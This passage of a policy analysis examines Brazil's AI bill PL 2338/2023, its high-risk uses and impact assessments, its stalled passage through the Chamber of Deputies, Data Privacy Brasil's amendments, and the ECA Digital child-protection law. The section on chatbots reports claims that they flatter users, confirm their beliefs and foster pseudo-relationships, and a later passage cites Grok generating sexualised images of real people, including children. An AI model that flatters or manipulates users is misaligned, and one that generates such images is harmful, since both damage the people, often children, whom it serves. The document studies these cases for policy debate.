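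High-risk uses are lawful but carry extra duties. Article 14 lists twelve, including recruitment, access to essential services, medical diagnosis, some systems that assist judges, border control and emotion recognition. Several count as high-risk only where the danger to people is significant. A system is not high-risk if it performs a narrow procedural task or does not influence the decision. The list overlaps awkwardly with the bans in article 13, which prohibits predicting crime from personality traits, while article 14 allows administrative authorities to make some predictions of offences by profiling people, as a high-risk use.

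Regulators can classify new uses as high-risk if the uses meet at least one of ten criteria, such as harm that is hard to reverse or a significant effect on a vulnerable group. Before doing so, they must allow public participation and analyse the impact of the new rule. Bioni had praised this flexibility in 2023, since a fixed list would soon be out of date. The flexibility also means companies will not know exactly which uses are high-risk until regulators publish their lists.

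### Algorithmic impact assessments

The main extra duty for high-risk systems is the algorithmic impact assessment. The developer, or the organisation using the system (the "applicator"), must carry out the assessment when putting the system on the market. How much each has to do depends on its role in the supply chain, and either can ask the other for the information it needs.

They must carry out the assessment before the system reaches the market, and for the specific setting in which people will use it. They must keep it up to date for as long as the system exists, at least whenever the system changes significantly. If they discover an unexpected and serious risk, they must immediately tell the regulator, the other companies in the chain and, where necessary, the people affected.

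Companies may choose their own method, but every assessment must record the risks and benefits to fundamental rights, the measures that reduce the risks, and how well those measures work. A company that must also prepare a data protection report under the LGPD can do the two together. The text does not require a children's rights impact assessment of the kind Data Privacy Brasil had proposed to the ANPD.

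The developer has to share the assessment with the regulator for its sector, but article 28 makes only the conclusions public, except for trade and industrial secrets. Article 44 creates an open database of public documents about the assessments. Outsiders might read that a system is acceptably safe without seeing the tests behind that judgment. The study had argued that publication would let society act as an overseer, which would be hard with the conclusions alone.

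### Example: software that marks admission essays

Suppose a public technical college buys software to help mark its admission essays. Article 14 classifies AI as high-risk when it is a determining factor in selecting students or in decisive assessments of their academic progress. The software is clearly high-risk if its mark decides who gets a place, but not if it only sorts essays into batches for human markers, because that is a narrow procedural task.

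The difficult case is software that suggests a mark which a teacher nearly always accepts. The software influences the result, so the exemption does not apply, but the college could say that the teacher's decision was the determining factor. Many schools would probably use the software this way, and regulators would have to decide how to treat it.

If the mark is decisive, the developer must complete an impact assessment before selling the software. The developer might test whether applicants who write in a regional style get lower marks, then add a human marker for borderline essays and measure how many errors that person catches. It is less clear whether the college must also do an assessment, because the duty refers to those who put a system on the market, and the college has only bought one. It is also unclear who would regulate the software, because the federal government has yet to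 name the authorities for each sector. If education had none, the ANPD would take on the role.

A rejected applicant could ask for a free explanation in simple language, contest the mark and request human review. Trade secrets limit the explanation. The college can skip human supervision of the system if supervision would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, provided it finds an effective alternative. That exception should be hard to use here, since people marked essays before the college used the software.

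Under article 23, a public body, such as a public college, must stop using a high-risk system if it cannot eliminate or substantially reduce the risks identified in the impact assessment. The same applies to companies that run public services. The section on impact assessments has no equivalent rule for an ordinary private college, which could record a serious remaining risk and keep using the system until a regulator or court intervened.

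### Assessments and bans

That possibility supports an older objection to impact assessments, that they can make a harmful system look respectable. A company can study the harm, list some safeguards and then cite the assessment as proof of responsibility. Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei N° 2338/2023* (2023) warned more broadly that, without active responsibility from the design stage onwards, AI could endorse structural discrimination.

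Data Privacy Brasil proposed combining impact assessments with bans. Its study placed prohibited uses at the top of a pyramid, because their risks outweigh their benefits, and high-risk systems below them. The organization wanted affected communities to take part in assessing those high-risk systems. This approach is good if the bans are firm and the participation is real, but the Senate weakened both.

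The organisation had criticised the use of emotion recognition in schools in Paraná. The approved text classes the technology as high-risk but does not ban it in general. If software cannot read feelings from faces, as the Federal University of Paraná researchers argued, more careful testing will not help. Article 23 would then require a public school to stop using it, but only if whoever wrote the assessment admitted that the product does not work.

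## The Chamber of Deputies and the new child-protection law, 2025 to 2026

The Chamber of Deputies received PL 2338/2023 in March 2025 and had not voted on it by early December 2026. *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs* (Leitão, 2026), a political column of 23 November, described the bill as stalled. In June the rapporteur, who writes the committee's report and proposes changes, had not finished his text, and no published version is known. The bill's prohibited and high-risk uses are therefore still the ones the Senate approved.

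While the bill was still pending, Brazil enacted a separate law, ECA Digital, in September 2025 to regulate the digital services children use. It contains the rule on targeted advertising that Meira and her co-authors argued for in 2021.

### Twenty months in the Chamber

Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, created a special committee for the bill in April 2025 through an *Ato da Presidência* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2025). He chose Aguinaldo Ribeiro, who had handled the tax reform, as rapporteur, and Luísa Canziani became chair. Such committees usually last 40 plenary sessions, according to Congresso em Foco, though the Chamber can extend the term.

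The committee planned to hold hearings from June to September 2025, then write a report, debate it and vote (Câmara dos Deputados, *Plano de Trabalho*, 2025). The hearings roughly kept to this schedule, with Data Privacy Brasil (2025) counting 12 between 20 May and 30 September. The committee continued to collect opinions afterwards, including at a seminar in the north-eastern city of Fortaleza on 24 November, which Carneiro and Fernandes summarised in *Informação Técnica*.

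On 9 June 2026 Motta ruled out a vote that week. Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, reported his reasons: Ribeiro's report was unfinished, other business was blocking the agenda, and the Chamber still had to talk to the Senate. The last may be the hardest to resolve, because if deputies amend a bill that began in the Senate, it goes back to the senators, who can accept or reject the changes. It makes sense for Motta to seek a deal first, but this also lets opponents delay the bill without winning a vote.

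By mid-July Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). On 1 October the bill was still under discussion, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

Leitão blames a group of deputies close to the big technology companies. He says the companies want to delay the vote as long as possible and, when they no longer can, to strip the text of its substance and leave risk classification and copyright to later regulation. This is plausible, given the lobbying in the Senate, but most of his evidence is about a different bill, on competition in digital markets. Two industry associations, Conselho Digital and Alai, had distributed letters asking deputies not to vote on that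 bill.

Ten days later the Chamber passed the competition bill and sent it to the Senate (Vilanova, 2026, *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil*), so the group could not block every bill it disliked. The AI bill has other problems, including a dispute over its requirement that AI developers pay the owners of copyrighted works (Caldero, 2026, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*).

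### What the Senate's text says about children

The bill lists the full protection of children and adolescents among its foundations. Instituto Alana's 2024 paper on AI had used similar terms, centered on absolute priority and the child's best interests. The foundations are general commitments that guide how judges and regulators interpret the rest of the bill. They help when a later article is ambiguous, but they do not specify what companies must do.

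Article 5 is more specific, requiring AI systems intended for vulnerable groups to be transparent throughout their life cycle and to use simple, clear language suited to the user's age and cognitive capacity. Developers must also take the best interests of these groups into account. The duty applies at every level of risk.

The word "intended" limits which systems are covered. A maths tutor sold to primary schools clearly is, but a general chatbot that the same pupils use for homework probably isn't, even if many more children use it. The duty to consider best interests is also weaker than article 14 of the LGPD, which makes those interests a condition. A developer could consider a child's interests, document them and still choose the more profitable design.

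Extending "best interests" from children to all vulnerable groups creates another problem. The phrase comes from the law on children, for whom other people often have to decide. Many disabled or elderly adults would reasonably object to a software company deciding what is best for them.

### The amendments of September 2025

Data Privacy Brasil sent the special committee its proposed amendments in September 2025, after Meira had left. Its researchers wrote them for the deputies' advisers, setting the Senate's wording beside their own. These are the changes that matter most for children and for impact assessments:

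| Subject | Senate's text | Data Privacy Brasil's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable group | No definition | People at greater risk of disproportionate harm from AI because of characteristics such as age, cognition, race or economic condition, with children and adolescents among the examples |
| Training data | General rights to privacy and data protection | A further right to object to the use of personal data for building databases and training AI |
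| High-risk uses | Sector regulators draw up detailed lists and analyse impact assessments | The same, plus a duty to provide ways of correcting biased or incorrect data |
| Preliminary assessment | Companies "may" assess their system's level of risk | Companies "must" do so |
| Method of impact assessment | A short list of minimum contents, with regulators to settle the rest | Four stages set by the law: preparation, identifying risks, reducing them and monitoring |
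| Sector regulators' rules on assessments | Each regulator can set criteria for its sector and decide when to relax the duty | Regulators may deal only with specific points, and only after the ANPD has published general rules |
| Public participation in assessments | Regulators decide when it is necessary | Compulsory, unless the ANPD simplifies or waives it after working with the sector regulator |

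The Senate's text uses "vulnerable group" more often than "vulnerability" but defines only the latter. Data Privacy Brasil feared disputes over what "vulnerable group" means and based its definition on the EU's AI Act, which prohibits systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. The organisation argued that vulnerable groups may be less able to judge risks, notice manipulation or react to unfair treatment.

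The definition would be an improvement for children, because no company could then claim that article 5 excludes them. But it is very broad for everyone else. Race and economic condition together could cover most Brazilians, and a duty designed for special cases would become the ordinary rule. The definition is also slightly circular, because a group counts as vulnerable if AI is more likely to harm it, and in some cases nobody will know that before assessing the system.

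### Objecting to AI training

The proposed right to object responds to companies such as X, LinkedIn and Meta, which decided to train AI on their users' data by default. They relied on legitimate interest and changed their terms of use and privacy policies. Article 18 of the LGPD already includes a right to object, but Data Privacy Brasil considers it ineffective and thinks the ANPD has not been able to keep up with so many companies. The existing right may be ineffective partly because it lets people object to processing done without their consent only where the company has broken the law, a condition the proposed right does not include.

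Even so, it would probably do little for children. They or their parents would have to learn that a company was using the data, find the form and fill it in, and most people never change their default settings. A rule against training on children's data unless the company can show that the training serves the children would put the burden on the company, and article 14 of the LGPD arguably contains that rule already. The amendment also does not explain what happens to a model that a company trained on someone's data before that person objected.

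### Chatbots that imitate people

In the same document, Data Privacy Brasil proposes a right not to suffer abusive AI manipulation that damages a person's autonomy. It argues that chatbots flatter their users and confirm what they already believe, and that people respond to software that talks like a person as if they had a relationship with it. It adds that heavy use may lead some people into paranoia or a distorted sense of reality, especially those with a condition such as bipolar disorder.

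The evidence for these claims is uneven. As the document notes, research on how people interact with computers provides good evidence of the second effect, which Google DeepMind researchers have recognised as a problem for autonomy and well-being. The document calls the third a risk and a legitimate concern. It argues that imitating a human being may be especially harmful to children because the parts of the brain responsible for moral judgement and decisions develop until about 25. This is an inference from brain development rather than evidence of what chatbots do to children, and it applies equally to adults in their early twenties.

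The proposal is still reasonable, because waiting for long-term studies would leave a generation of children using these products before their effects were known. In practice, the organisation expects developers to limit how human their products seem. But the amendment does not define "abusive", so a regulator would have to decide whether the word covers a chatbot telling a lonely 14-year-old that it missed her. The Senate's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities would not settle this either, because the ban applies only if the person harms herself or others.

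A further amendment would require a label on commercial or advertising content that AI has generated or altered. The label might help adults, but it would do little for a seven-year-old who cannot recognise an advert.

### High-risk uses and the order of rule-making

The chapter on risk categories changes surprisingly little. It adds no prohibited or high-risk uses and does not even propose banning emotion recognition in schools. The only change is the new duty concerning biased and incorrect data, which Data Privacy Brasil justifies by citing the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact and European rules on data governance. The duty falls on sector regulators, who do not normally hold the data and could at most make companies correct it. The amendment would be clearer if it required that directly.

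The proposals on impact assessment are more ambitious. The Senate left much of the procedure to regulators in each sector, such as health or banking. The organisation thinks this will delay enforcement, since inspectors cannot easily judge an assessment until they have rules for it. It also thinks this would be unfair, because companies whose regulator acts quickly would face full duties before companies in other sectors. And the ANPD might later issue rules that contradict those a sector regulator has already written.

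It proposes that the law itself list what an assessment must record, including foreseeable risks, the number of people a system might harm, how the system works, test results and the risk that remains after safeguards. The ANPD would then publish general rules, and sector regulators could add their own only after that.

The first part is better. A company could start work on the day the law took effect, and the list includes test results, with special attention to discrimination, while the Senate asks mainly for conclusions about risks and benefits. The second part could recreate the delay it is meant to prevent, because one slow agency would now hold up every sector.

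The drafting also needs review. One new article sets out the full list, and the next provides for a "simplified procedure" without limiting it to small companies or any other group. A company could read this as permission to choose the simplified procedure over the full list.

Data Privacy Brasil argues that making the preliminary assessment compulsory would save companies money, because they would know early whether they needed the full one. This is true for a company with a borderline product. The assessment would be an extra task for a company whose product is obviously harmless, although the ANPD could simplify it.

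### Participation by children

The Senate had removed workers' right to take part in impact assessments. Data Privacy Brasil asked the Chamber for a broader right, covering anyone affected by a high-risk system, which associations could exercise on people's behalf. It drew on a 2025 article by Margot Kaminski and Gianclaudio Malgieri, who argue that affected people have rights in the process and are more than stakeholders to consult. Under its proposal, the assessment would have to identify specific risks to vulnerable groups, and the company would have to invite those groups to take part.

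This comes closer than anything in the Senate's text to the children's rights impact assessment that the organisation had proposed to the ANPD. The developer of a facial recognition system for schools might have to hear from pupils, or from a body such as Instituto Alana, before selling it. The amendment does not explain how to consult young children, or what happens if the company consults people but changes nothing. It does require the assessment to consider people's objections to the system, and a regulator could check whether it did.

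### Industry and the rapporteur's "living law"

Business critics think the Senate's text is already too uncertain. In May 2026, a piece in Jornal Empresas & Negócios argued that a law promising predictability could create uncertainty instead if the Chamber left it unchanged. The newspaper also mentioned a companion government bill to create the national system of AI regulation. Two months later, Startupi complained that the postponement had left a regulatory vacuum while companies had to adapt quickly to the electoral court's strict requirements for the 2026 campaign.

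Together, these complaints are a better argument for a clear law than for no law. Data Privacy Brasil similarly warns that, without a minimum method, regulators might punish companies that assessed their systems in good faith but in the wrong way. The two sides disagree about how much work the law should require, and neither has estimated what that work would cost.

Ribeiro has given only a general idea of what he wants. PB Agora's *Em Lisboa, Aguinaldo defende ‘Lei Viva’ para IA* (2026) reported that he argued for a "living law" on AI at a forum in Lisbon in June 2026. The phrase suggests a law that regulators can adapt as the technology changes, which would be useful for a bill the jurists drafted in 2022. But such a law is hard to reconcile with the wish to write the stages of an impact assessment into statute. And if Leitão is right about the companies' strategy, they would accept a short,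 flexible law that leaves risk classification for later. Until Ribeiro publishes his report, nobody outside the negotiations can tell which kind of flexibility he has in mind.

### ECA Digital

Congress moved much faster on digital services for children. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva signed ECA Digital on 17 September 2025, and it took effect in March 2026. It applies to products and services aimed at children and adolescents, and also to those they are likely to use. A chatbot popular with teenagers can come under the law even if its developer intended it for adults. Article 5 of the AI bill does not include this likely-use test.

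Companies must design their services to reduce risks such as sexual exploitation, self-harm and gambling, and must offer tools for parents. Services with content unsuitable for minors must verify users' ages and can no longer just ask them to declare that they are 18. Social networks must link the accounts of users aged up to 16 to a parent or guardian. The law also bans loot boxes (paid random prizes) in video games that minors are likely to play.

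The law prohibits companies from profiling children and adolescents to target commercial adverts at them. It also bans analysing emotions for this purpose, which would cover the use that Henriques, Meira and Hartung feared when they cited Facebook's leaked memo. They had to infer a ban on targeting from other rules, but the law now states it explicitly for everyone under 18. Their conclusion about advertising to under-12s still depends on the consumer code.

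ECA Digital follows the 2022 report less closely on its proposal to let teenagers consent for themselves in sensitive matters, and gives more weight to parental supervision than the report did. Linking a 15-year-old's account to a parent does not necessarily show the parent what she reads, but it could easily discourage her from reading about such matters.

The ANPD enforces the law. It can issue warnings and fine a company up to 10% of its group's revenue in Brazil, capped at 50 million reais per violation. Only a court can suspend or ban a service. The cap is low for the largest platforms, so the threat of suspension probably matters more to them. The law adds to the agency's workload, which is a practical reason to worry about making every other AI regulator wait for its rules.

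In January 2026, before ECA Digital took effect, the ANPD, federal prosecutors and the national consumer secretariat recommended that the social network X stop its built-in chatbot, Grok, from generating sexualised images of real people, including children. The case shows how ECA Digital and the AI bill differ. Rules about children's accounts would not have protected a child who appeared in such an image but had never used X. The AI bill would address the tool itself by banning systems that enable the production of child sexual abuse material.

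Data Privacy Brasil relied on ECA Digital in its June 2026 answers to the French embassy. The law supports the organisation's arguments about chatbots more firmly than those about the school technology that Meira criticised at the UN. Schools use attendance cameras on pupils, and it is doubtful whether that makes the cameras a service the pupils use. For such systems, the duty to assess risks to pupils' rights in advance is still mostly in the bill that the Chamber has not passed.
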